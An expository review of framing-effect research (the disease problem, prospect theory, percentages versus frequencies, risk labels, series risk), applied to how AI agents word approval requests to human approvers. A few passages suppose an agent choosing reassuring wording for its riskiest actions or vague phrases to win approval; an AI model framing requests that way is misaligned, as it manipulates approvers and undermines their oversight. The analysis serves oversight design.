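The lung cancer respondents compared two treatments, but an approver often has a single estimate and two possible answers, as does a court deciding whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, varied the wording of actuarial estimates, which are probabilities of violence calculated from statistics about similar people. Participants generally chose commitment when told that a person had a 26% probability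 of being violent, but release when told that the person had a 74% probability of not being violent.

No single judgment of how bad the two possible errors are justifies both decisions. At a 26% risk, detention does less expected harm than release only if a violent act is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a needless detention. A decision-maker can put the ratio above or below that figure, but the choice between the words "violence" and "no violence" is no reason to change it.

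The effect was greatest at moderate levels of risk, as one would expect if people have thresholds. When a risk is far above or below someone's threshold, a modest influence from the wording won't change their answer. The same presumably holds for approvers, so wording should matter most for borderline requests. A wrong answer to one of these usually does little expected harm, since approving and refusing have nearly equal expected losses. But an agent that makes thousands of such requests could gain a good deal from favorable wording.

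Of these experiments, this one is the most like an approval request, because the reader must act on a probability that someone else calculated. But the decision was about a person's liberty, and wording may affect people more or less when they are deciding on a software update.

### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Most people (72%) chose the sure program.

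A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure program.

Both programs have an expected toll of 400 deaths, so neither choice is a mistake in itself. Officials might choose differently depending on how cautious they are, but that doesn't explain why the majority preference reversed when only the wording changed.

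Each participant saw only one wording, so the experiment can't establish Kühberger's interpretation that about a quarter of them showed no framing effect. The two percentages imply that between 50% and 72% of people would have switched from the sure program to the gamble if they had read about deaths instead of lives saved.

Later studies repeatedly found the effect, though it was usually smaller. A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues covered more than 40 studies of similar problems. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss, a difference of 22 percentage points. In a series of small experiments reported in 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the probabilities, the amounts, the order of the options and what was at stake, including money, animals and crops. The effect averaged about 26 points and appeared in nearly all the variations.

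Estimates of the effect, measured in standard deviations, have risen over time. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, published in 1998, combined over 200 results from some 30,000 participants and found an effect of 0.31. An extended analysis 20 years later corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results and found 0.52. Such a correction would not normally increase an estimate, and the second analysis also included newer studies. The *Many Labs* replication project, which found 0.60, is better evidence because it counted every participating laboratory's result, whether or not it was significant. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

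An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. Average effects in the 2018 analysis ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the type of task and the study design.

It is hard to predict who will be affected by framing. Kühberger found no consistent relationship between susceptibility and thinking style, and skill with numbers made little difference. Circumstances seem to matter more, since studies have found larger effects under time pressure and smaller ones when people had to deliberate. Giving approvers more time might therefore reduce framing effects more than recruiting people who are good at mathematics.

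Most of these choices were hypothetical. One experiment found the usual wording effect with both real and hypothetical payments, but only when the amounts were large enough. With small amounts, people gambled whatever the wording.

### How prospect theory explains the disease problem

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, accounts for the reversal. It describes how people choose between risky options, and it departs from expected loss in three ways.

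People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final states. Readers told that "200 people will be saved" may start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as a gain. Those told that "400 people will die" may start from everyone being alive and count the deaths as a loss.

Second, each additional unit matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200, and the same is true of losses. In the version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value v of an outcome x is

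v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent is below 1, which produces the diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Both numbers are medians from choices about money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

In the disease problem, saving 200 people has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 has a value of about 278, and a one-third chance of it is worth about 93, so the sure program is better. When the outcomes are worded as deaths, the certain loss of 400 lives has a value of about −439. The loss of 600 has a value of about −627, and a two-thirds chance of it is worth about −418, so the gamble is better. This reversal comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity, because the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both loss options and doesn't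 change which one is better.

Third, people don't weight outcomes by their probabilities. As *Rediscovering Risk* explains, a probability's impact on a choice depends on how people perceive it as well as on how likely the event is. The 1992 version replaces the probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a loss with a probability of 1%, the numerator is 0.01^0.69 = 0.0417 and the denominator is 1.051, which gives a weight of 0.040. A 1% chance of a loss therefore influences decisions about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighted losses by their actual probabilities.

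Suppose an approver can allow an action with a 1% chance of losing $20,000, or refuse it at a sure cost of $300. The expected loss from allowing it is $200, so a risk-neutral approver allows it. Ignoring the factor of 2.25, which again cancels out, the sure loss has a value of −151 and the $20,000 loss a value of −6,094. Multiplying the larger loss by its 1% probability gives −61, which is better than −151, so the approver allows the action. Multiplying it by the decision weight of 0.040 instead gives about −242, so the approver refuses and pays the $300, in effect buying insurance against the larger loss.

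In the disease problem, by contrast, the reversal remains after weighting. A one-third chance of a gain has a weight of 0.34, and a two-thirds chance of a loss has a weight of 0.56, which makes the gamble look even better when the outcomes are worded as deaths.

The theory therefore predicts that the usual pattern reverses when probabilities are low, with people gambling for gains and playing safe with losses. Kühberger and colleagues tested this in their 1999 meta-analysis and found no reversal in framing experiments. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to approval requests, where the probabilities of harm are usually low.

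### The associations of good and bad words

Prospect theory was meant for choices between options that differ in risk, and it explains risky-choice framing better than the other framing effects. It explains little about why beef seems better when it is "75% lean", since no gamble is involved. Researchers have also used loss aversion to explain goal framing, but that effect is so small that there is little to explain.

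For attribute framing, most researchers favor a simpler account. The word "lean" brings good things to mind and "fat" brings bad ones, and these associations affect how people judge the whole product. "Intact" and "destroyed" could do the same for a database update. Direct experience seems to weaken the effect, since a label influences people less, or not at all, when they taste the product, but an approver usually can't try out a database update before allowing it.

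The association account may also explain the disease problem. The description of the sure program, "200 people will be saved," omits the 400 who will die, while the description of the gamble gives both outcomes. The sure program therefore sounds purely good when described by lives saved and purely bad when described by deaths, while the gamble sounds mixed either way. When Kühberger and Gradl had people rate the options separately, the wording changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble.

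Further support comes from experiments that added or removed parts of the description. The framing effect disappeared when the sure option read "200 people saved and 400 people not saved", which is why showing both wordings is a candidate remedy for approval screens. Prospect theory can explain this result if the fuller description leaves the reference point unclear. It has more trouble explaining why the effect also disappeared when the experimenters left out the statement that, with a two-thirds probability, nobody would be saved. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so omitting the statement should make no difference.

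Fuzzy-trace theory, a third account, holds that people reduce the numbers to their gist. They prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or no one will be saved", but prefer "some will die or no one will die" to "some will die", so this theory also predicts the reversal. In 2023, Huizenga and colleagues compared formal versions of four models and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of them. A single mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain every framing effect, and a fix based on only one mechanism may fail.

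### Does a framing effect show that people are irrational?

The usual argument that it does has three premises:

1. The two wordings describe the same options.
2. A rational person who reads two descriptions of the same options makes the same decision either way.
3. The wording changes some people's decisions.

It follows that those people are not deciding rationally. The experiments establish the third premise, so the dispute is about the other two.

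Tversky and Kahneman call the second premise invariance and regard it as so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. In their formulation, people who would agree on reflection that two descriptions are of the same problem should make the same choice under both, even when they have not reflected.

They also show that violating invariance can cost money. In one experiment, 150 people made two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the participants, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose it, although everyone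 who was shown the totals chose it. The same pattern appeared in a smaller version with real money. An approver who answers requests one at a time also doesn't see the combined totals.

People also seem to accept consistency as a standard for their own choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms. Some students may just have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see nothing wrong with their inconsistencies.

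The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez nevertheless rejects the second premise. In a Greek tragedy, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Bermúdez argues that he can rationally value the act differently under each description, even though he knows that both describe the same act. Kühberger replies that this is much harder to defend for a project described as having a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. His reply seems right, because obedience and murder raise different moral considerations, while the 30% chance of failure adds no consideration to the 70% chance of success.

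#### What a speaker's choice of wording reveals

Sher and McKenzie dispute the first premise. They accept that "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, but they argue that the reader also learns which wording the writer chose, and that choice may be informative. People tend to call a cup half full when they expected it to be emptier. Similarly, a doctor may talk about survival when a treatment saves more patients than usual.

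If speakers use positive wording more often when a fact that matters to the decision is true than when it is false, the wording gives readers useful evidence about that fact. Suppose half of all updates are safer than most, and engineers use positive wording for 80% of the safer ones and 40% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a positively worded update has a 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67% chance of being one of the safer ones, while a negatively worded update has a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% chance.

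Sher and McKenzie conclude that invariance should apply only to descriptions that convey the same information, including what the speaker's choice of wording reveals. They find strong evidence that attribute wordings carry such information, and less clear evidence for choices like the one in the disease problem.

This is a good reason not to call everyone in these experiments irrational, but it doesn't fully justify their decisions. Bayes' rule supports a shift in the observed direction, but it doesn't justify a shift of just any size. Knowing the speaker's attitude is also less useful when the speaker has given the number. If the risk of the fast update is known to be 2 in 1,000, learning that an engineer considers this low does not change the expected loss. The engineer's opinion might still help someone who didn't know whether 2 in 1,000 was unusual, or who suspected that the number was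 rough.

An experiment with starlings gives another reason for doubt. Marsh and Kacelnik trained the birds to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds trained to expect seven, for whom four was a loss, were more inclined to gamble. They had no speaker's choice of words to interpret, so the result suggests that reference points can change decisions without language. It doesn't refute Sher and McKenzie, because changing what a bird expects is a different procedure from rewording a sentence.

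#### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

David Mandel also disputes the first premise, but his objection is about what the numbers mean. Someone who says "I have $20" doesn't necessarily mean exactly $20. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", the sure program has fewer expected deaths than the gamble, and if they read "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die", it has more. People who choose the sure program under the first wording and the gamble under the second would then be choosing the option with fewer expected deaths both times.

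In experiments published in 2014, Mandel found that most people read the numbers as "at least", and that the framing effect vanished when the description said "exactly". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect survived when they removed the ambiguity, so the matter isn't settled. The "at least" reading also can't explain the starling results. It may well account for part of the effect in people, but not all of it.

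In *When Half Is at Least 50%*, Mandel and Kelly (2024) extend the question to how wording affects frequency estimates, which are closer to what an approver reads. By the same logic, "998 in 1,000 leave the records intact" could mean at least 998, and so at most two failures, while "2 in 1,000 destroy the records" could mean two or more. Adding "exactly" would remove the ambiguity but would usually be false, since the agent's figure is an estimate. "About 2 in 1,000, and possibly more or fewer" would be more accurate.

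### When a fixed template chose the wording

The argument from the speaker's choice applies only when the speaker chooses the wording. Suppose a company's approval screen always prints "X in 1,000 such actions destroy data" and the agent supplies only the number. In the engineers' example, the wording then leaves the chance that an update is safer than most at 50%, because safe and dangerous actions are described in the same negative terms. The company may have chosen "destroy" because it wants approvers to be cautious, but that applies equally to every request.

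An approver who knows about the template therefore has no reason to infer anything about a particular action from the template's wording. If the approver would still have answered differently under a positively worded template, Sher and McKenzie's argument no longer justifies the difference. The associations of "destroy" and "intact" could still affect the answer, as could a reference point or reading numbers as "at least". An experiment could measure how much of the framing effect remains by telling half of its participants that a fixed template produced the wording and comparing the effect in the two halves.

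An approver could also convert a survival rate into a mortality rate, or the reverse. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review of research on framing, point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. But Tversky and Kahneman conclude from their experiments that people don't do this spontaneously, even when it takes only a subtraction.

If the model chooses the wording itself, the approver has to consider what the choice depends on. A model trained on human writing might have picked up the human habit of using positive wording for unusually good prospects, which would make the wording informative. A model that had learned to get its requests approved might instead save its most reassuring wording for its riskiest actions. Suppose the percentages in the engineers' example are reversed, so that the model uses positive wording for 40% of the safer updates and 80% of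 the others. A positively worded update then has only a 33% chance of being one of the safer ones, and the approver should trust it less. Approvers usually can't tell which kind of model they have, so they can't know whether positive wording should raise or lower their trust.

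## Percentages, frequencies, time periods and risk labels

An agent that names the bad outcome can still give the risk of the fast update as a percentage, "0.2%", or as the equivalent frequency, "2 in 1,000 updates". It can also call the update "low risk", call the loss of the records "unlikely", or give the risk over a whole year of updates. An approver can't work out the 0.2% from the last three without knowing more, such as what the agent means by "low" or how many updates it makes in a year.

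### "20%" and "20 out of 100"

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient, Mr. Jones, from a psychiatric hospital. Some read that patients similar to Mr. Jones had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, while others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one. Of those who read the percentage, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those who read the frequency.

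Both versions referred to patients similar to Mr. Jones, so the clinicians had the same facts. Slovic and colleagues attribute the gap to mental images, with people picturing one man who will probably harm nobody when they read "20%" and 20 violent people when they read "20 out of 100".

The research consisted of three mail surveys of members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law. One went to all 1,487 members, and 409 replied. The response rates were 28%, 42.6% and 46.6%, according to the data archive that Slovic and Monahan (2013) deposited. Most recipients of each survey did not reply, and they might have reacted differently from those who did.

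If mental images cause the effect, anything else that makes violence easier to picture should also make clinicians more cautious. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) tested this on 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work, varying the number format and how vividly the text described the violence. Frequencies and vivid descriptions each led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. They may find violence easier to picture because they see more of it. The difference between subgroups could also be due to chance, so the study only partly supports the imagery explanation.

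An experiment with 678 general adult psychiatrists came closer to the original result. All of them considered admitting the same patient with the same risk, and more chose admission when they read a frequency than when they read a percentage. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported test statistic implies a gap of at most about 10 percentage points. In a survey of 403 judges that shares its title, *Communicating violence risk*, with the psychologists' study, judges ruled no more restrictively after reading a frequency than after reading a percentage or a category. But only about 80 judges saw each type of message, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

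Stating a risk as a frequency therefore seems to make some professionals more cautious, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. The effect on approvers may be smaller, because few people find a failed database update as frightening to imagine as a violent patient.

The format also influences the estimates people give. Clinicians in the surveys by Slovic and colleagues gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more room for small values, and training in such judgments did not remove this effect. They also gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales. A company that asks its engineers to rate the risk of an agent's actions could have the same problem. If the options are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, an engineer who believes the risk is 0.2% has to choose between 0%, which is too low, and 10%, which is 50 times too high.

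### Why frequencies help people combine probabilities

Suppose 1% of an agent's commands would destroy data. A monitoring program flags 90% of the destructive commands and 5% of the harmless ones. An approver who sees a flagged command wants to know how likely it is to be destructive.

Many people would guess something near 90%. The answer is easier to see in counts. Out of 1,000 commands, 10 are destructive, and the monitor flags 9 of them. Of the 990 harmless commands, it flags about 50. So 9 of the 59 flagged commands are destructive, or about 15%. With percentages, the approver has to calculate

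(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15.

In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people 15 problems of this kind. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46% when they used counts.

Counts help because the 9 and the 50 come from the same 1,000 commands, so they already reflect how rare destructive commands are. A request that mentions "90 out of 100 destructive commands and 5 out of 100 harmless ones" also uses frequencies, but it doesn't show how rare destructive commands are because each 100 is a separate group.

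Clinicians who read about Mr. Jones had no figures to combine. The frequency made them more cautious, but there is no sign that it corrected a misunderstanding, and more caution isn't necessarily better. If civil commitment is decided by weighing expected harms, a 20% risk of violence justifies detention only for someone who thinks a violent act is more than four times as bad as a needless detention.

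*Communicating violence risk information*, a study of 60 experienced forensic clinicians, uses a more helpful standard, which is whether decisions place higher-risk cases under greater supervision than lower-risk ones. Each clinician considered one person of relatively high risk and one of relatively low risk. A summary statement of the likelihood of violence improved risk communication.

### "Likely", "unlikely" and other words for probability

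In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s guide to the probability words in its reports, "likely" means 66% to 100% and "unlikely" means 0% to 33%. A fast update has a 2 in 1,000 risk of destroying the records in the original database and a 2 in 10 risk of destroying those in the fragile one. An agent following this guide could call both outcomes "unlikely", even though the approver should allow the first update and refuse the second.

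Few readers have in mind a guide that matches risk phrases to percentages. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 people in the UK to translate five of the IPCC's phrases into percentages. Participants put "likely" at 69% on average, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for risks of 1% or less, but the median answer for that phrase was 5%, and one person answered 95%.

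Before translating the phrases, these people had drawn lottery tickets whose chances of winning were described with them. Each ticket was worth either £2 or nothing, and people named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under payment rules that rewarded honest answers. A comparison group of 51 people saw numbers instead of phrases. For a ticket with a 75% chance of winning, worth 150 pence on average, people who saw the number asked for 154 pence and people who saw "likely" asked for 140.

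Misreading the word does not seem to fully explain the gap. When Bodenberger and Thommes compared only people who had translated "likely" roughly as intended, and adjusted for age and gender, the gap was 23 pence. They attribute it to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% still doesn't know whether the writer meant that.

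This evidence is suggestive but not strong. In the full sample, a simple comparison of the prices met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and the restricted comparison for "likely" included only 61 of the 149 people. The effect also disappeared at the low probabilities that matter most for approval requests. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning was worth 2 pence, but people asked for about 75 pence even when they had read "1%" rather than "exceptionally unlikely".

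Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, also paid people according to their choices among gambles described in words. Participants gambled about half the time and showed no significant risk aversion, and the researchers conclude that verbal probabilities do not bias responses. Both results could be right, because people might not avoid verbal gambles in general but still pay less for a ticket described in words than for one with a number.

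Words can also draw attention to an outcome, as in "it is possible that this update will destroy the records", or to its absence, as in "it is doubtful that this update will destroy the records", even if the writer has the same small probability in mind. Bodenberger and Thommes cite experiments by Teigen and Brun in which even low numerical probabilities worked more like "possible" than "doubtful". An agent could therefore make a request more reassuring by replacing "a 0.2% chance of data loss" with "data loss is unlikely".

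People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Vague words appeal to writers partly because they protect credibility when a forecast goes wrong. If an agent calls the loss of records "unlikely" and the records are then lost, nobody can show that the forecast was mistaken. The same is true of the phrases language models use to express confidence in their own answers.

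### What a risk label leaves out

"Medium risk" is vaguer than "unlikely" because it depends on more than probability. *Risk assessment in clinical practice* explains that formal definitions of risk in mental health services generally combine how severe a harm would be, how soon it might happen and how probable it is, but that people don't always use the word consistently. An agent might use "medium" for both a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing every record and a 1 in 5 chance of an error message that someone has to clear by hand. An approver who sees only the label can't tell which kind of risk it describes.

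A label also reflects the labeller's view of how much risk is acceptable, and such views can differ as widely as the judges' thresholds for commitment did. Even one person's labels may shift with the scale used to estimate likelihood. In the surveys by Slovic and colleagues, clinicians who gave the same estimate of likelihood judged the patient to be a higher risk when they had made the estimate on a frequency scale.

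Labels can change decisions even when the underlying risk stays the same. The experiment with 678 psychiatrists also varied whether the text called the patient's risk "high" or "low", and more psychiatrists chose admission when they read "high". Responding to the label may be reasonable, because the choice of label, like a speaker's choice between "survive" and "die", could be evidence about the case.

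*Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) tested how 155 former jurors judged a defendant's likelihood of violence after listening to an expert's evidence. Some heard only that he was a "medium risk", and others heard only what treatment and supervision he would need. Both groups severely overestimated the likelihood. Jurors who heard a number mostly stayed close to it, including those who also heard the label and the treatment plan. Adding a bar chart and a medical example to explain the number made no difference.

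Jurors' decisions about the sentence and about release did not differ between the versions, although their estimates did. The null result is weak evidence, because each version had only about 26 jurors and, as the researchers suggest, the seriousness of the crime may have outweighed everything else. With Mr. Jones, by contrast, decisions changed without any sign of better understanding. An experiment that measures only estimates or only decisions is therefore a poor guide to the other.

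Numbers worked less well in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (2019), by Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues. The expert estimated the risk at 17% within seven years and 31% within ten, but 103 former jurors gave estimates ranging from about 40% to 62%. Those who had heard the numbers gave the lowest estimates, though these were still too high. A second sample of 199 people, mostly undergraduates, overestimated the risk slightly less.

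One possible reason for such errors is that experts call a defendant "medium" relative to other offenders, most of whom may never be violent again, while jurors imagine the middle of a scale from 0% to 100%. If approvers also took an agent's "medium risk" to mean about 50%, they could overestimate a 2 in 1,000 chance more than a hundredfold. Experience with an agent might correct this, or it might teach approvers to ignore the label.

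One reasonable argument for labels is that exact probabilities can suggest too much precision. Many clinicians avoid them because they doubt that research supports such specific numbers and fear misleading the court. An agent's percentage could mislead an approver in the same way if the agent has no failure data and writes "0.2%" because the request has a box for a percentage. But a label would hide the agent's ignorance just as well. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, from very few cases" would give the approver more information than either.

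### The group behind the number

Even an accurate percentage can leave readers unsure what it is a percentage of. In focus groups on medical risk, a woman told her risk was 10% asked, "10% of what?" An approver could ask the same about "a 0.2% risk of data loss". It could mean that 2 in 1,000 updates destroy every record, or that every update destroys 2 in 1,000 records. The expected loss may be similar, but a firm that could easily replace a few records might not survive losing them all. A writer who uses a frequency at least has to name what is being counted.

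The writer still has to choose which group of databases a frequency describes. Suppose that 99% of a company's databases are like the original one and 1% are fragile. Across all of them, fast updates destroy the records about 4 times in 1,000 and careful updates about 2 times in 1,000. An agent could truthfully quote these averages in every request. At $200,000 per database, the extra expected loss from working fast would be about $400, more than the $300 saving, so an approver following the expected-loss rule would refuse every fast update. That would be wrong for 99% of the databases, where the extra expected loss is only $200. Refusal would be right for the fragile ones, but an approver who saw only the average would not know that their risk is 2 in 10.

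A figure from a narrower group is more relevant but is based on fewer cases. If the agent has updated only five fragile databases, its record is weak evidence of how the sixth update will go. The approver needs to know which group the agent counted and how many cases it contains.

### The period behind the number

The defendant in the smaller juror study had a 17% risk over seven years and a 31% risk over ten. Readers can't reliably convert one figure into the other. If the risk were the same every year, 17% over seven years would become about 23% over ten, not 31%. Extracts in Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* show that the 155 jurors overestimated the risk for periods the expert had not mentioned, whatever the format.

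The time period over which a risk is stated can also change how serious it seems. In the mid-1980s, traffic accidents killed nearly 45,000 Americans a year, which *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* compares to a full passenger jet crashing every day. But the risk of dying on a single car trip was only about 1 in 3.5 million. In a 1978 experiment, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave some students the risk per trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving, which was about 1 in 100 for death. About 10% of the first group expected to change their seat belt use, while 39% of the second expected to use seat belts more. These were only stated intentions, but approvers, like drivers, repeatedly face a tiny risk and decide about it one occasion at a time.

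### One update or 500

Suppose the company has to make 500 updates, each to a separate database worth $200,000, and that the outcome of one update does not affect the others. The chance that every careful update succeeds is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or 0.999^500. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

1 − 0.999^500 = 39% if the agent works carefully, and

1 − 0.998^500 = 63% if it works fast.

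| | One update | 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss, careful | 0.1% | 39% |
| Chance of any loss, fast | 0.2% | 63% |
| Extra expected loss from working fast | $200 | $100,000 |
| Saving from working fast | $300 | $150,000 |
| Net gain from working fast | $100 | $50,000 |

The same plan can be described as having a 0.2% chance of losing a database per update or a 63% chance over the whole series of updates. The lower figure sounds like a reason to allow the plan, and the higher one like a reason to refuse it. The period makes no difference to a risk-neutral approver, because expected losses and savings both add up across updates. If each update passes the expected-loss rule, the series does too.

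However, the approver would underestimate the extra expected loss by putting the two percentages for the series into that rule. The gap between 39% and 63% is 24 percentage points, and 24% of $200,000 is $48,000, less than half of the true figure. The percentages give the chance of *at least one* loss and don't include further losses. With the fast method, there is a 26% chance of losing two or more databases.

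For an approver who is not risk-neutral, the series can matter more than the single update. A firm that could not survive the loss of one database would face a 63% chance of ruin by the fast route, in exchange for $150,000. If its approver treats each extra 0.1 percentage points as negligible, the firm will accept that gamble without anyone having considered it. Even the careful route has a 39% chance of ruin, which might persuade the firm to pay for backups before the agent starts, although no single request would give it much reason to do so.

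A fixed limit on the risk of each update has the same weakness. Every careful update satisfies a rule that forbids risks above 1 in 1,000, yet 500 of them together are quite likely to cause a loss. To keep the chance of any loss across all 500 below 1%, the company would have to limit the risk of each update to about 1 in 50,000.

The approver should also look at the series when the updates could fail together. Suppose there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that the agent's script contains a flaw that destroys every database it touches, and otherwise the script is harmless. The risk of each update is still 2 in 1,000, and the expected loss over 500 updates is still $200,000. But the chance of any loss is now 0.2% instead of 63%, and the loss would be $100 million. An approver who sees "2 in 1,000" on each request can't tell whether the updates would fail independently or together.

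Sometimes a single click approves a whole series of actions, as with Claude Code's option to accept a command and not be asked again about commands of its kind. The relevant risk is then that of the whole series, not just the next command. Such permission also removes a safeguard. If the third update destroys a database, an approver who still receives separate requests can question whether the risk was really 2 in 1,000 before the agent starts the fourth.

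## AI systems describing their own accuracy and risk

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the wording, which described drugs, diseases, defendants and lottery tickets. An agent's request may instead describe the AI system itself, as in "correct in 95% of tests", and the system may have written that description.

People might distort a stated accuracy in the same way they distort the probability of a gamble. For example, if the parameter γ in prospect theory's formula for decision weights is 0.75 (1 would mean no distortion), an accuracy of 90% counts as about 81%, and an error rate of 10% counts as about 16%.

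Such a distortion would make negative wording slightly more attractive. An AI described as "wrong 10% of the time" would seem to be wrong 16% of the time and so right 84% of the time, compared with 81% for one described as "right 90% of the time". If positive wording does win more trust, something else must explain it.

### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students played the role of clinicians and classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on which of two cell colors was more common. A simulated AI displayed a recommendation above each of 60 images. It was wrong on 10 of them, always on the same kind of sample. Some students had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest had read no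 figure. The students then classified 25 more images without the AI.

On the samples that the AI misjudged, students made errors 13% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 20% after reading "80% correct" and 29% after reading no figure. Accepting wrong advice in this task is roughly comparable to approving an unsafe request.

The data don't establish the abstract's conclusion that emphasizing errors worked better than emphasizing accuracy. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The gap between the error and accuracy wordings was 7 percentage points. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 5 points in the opposite direction to about 18 points in the expected one, so the results are compatible with either a large framing effect or none.

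Two further experiments replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors on samples the AI misjudged | Later errors on such samples, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
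| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment, but in the third, which used the same text, it made little difference while the AI was on. People who read it still made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped once the AI was turned off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the unassisted group, while the unwarned group still did. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage.

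The figures and warnings did not noticeably increase errors on images where the AI was right. This is encouraging, but the students could check the answer themselves by judging which color was more common. An approver who doubts an agent's description of a script often can't check it so easily, and may respond to a warning by refusing safe actions as well as unsafe ones.

Knowing roughly how often the AI failed was not enough to keep students from following its bad advice. Those who had read no accuracy figure estimated its error rate at 22%, the closest estimate to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice the most. Those who had read "80% correct" estimated the error rate at 35%.

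Vicente and Matute review earlier research, which is just as mixed. In 2005, Lacson and colleagues found that people used a diagnostic aid differently when it was described as "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found no difference between positive and negative wording in experiments published in 2020 and 2023, although people who saw either figure accepted the AI's recommendations less often than people who saw no figure.

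*Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024) used a task closer to an approval request. Its 750 participants acted as recruiters, considering 15 job applicants one at a time and deciding whether to invite each to an interview. They saw the applicant's grades and experience, along with an AI system's prediction worded as a probability of success, a probability of failure, or both. The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Fewer than half of the participants passed both attention checks, but the result was the same among those who did.

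The measure could have hidden an effect, though. People counted as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or rejected one with a lower chance. If positive wording made people more willing to invite everyone, agreement would rise for strong candidates and fall for weak ones, and the changes would partly cancel out. Sánchez Olszewski offers another explanation, that the grades and work experience drew attention away from the wording. An approver who has only the agent's own summary would lack that kind of additional information.

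### Instructions and descriptions

Researchers found a larger effect when they varied whether the AI told people what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

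Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The researchers had also biased one version of the AI system so that it suggested calling the police more often when the man was Black or Muslim.

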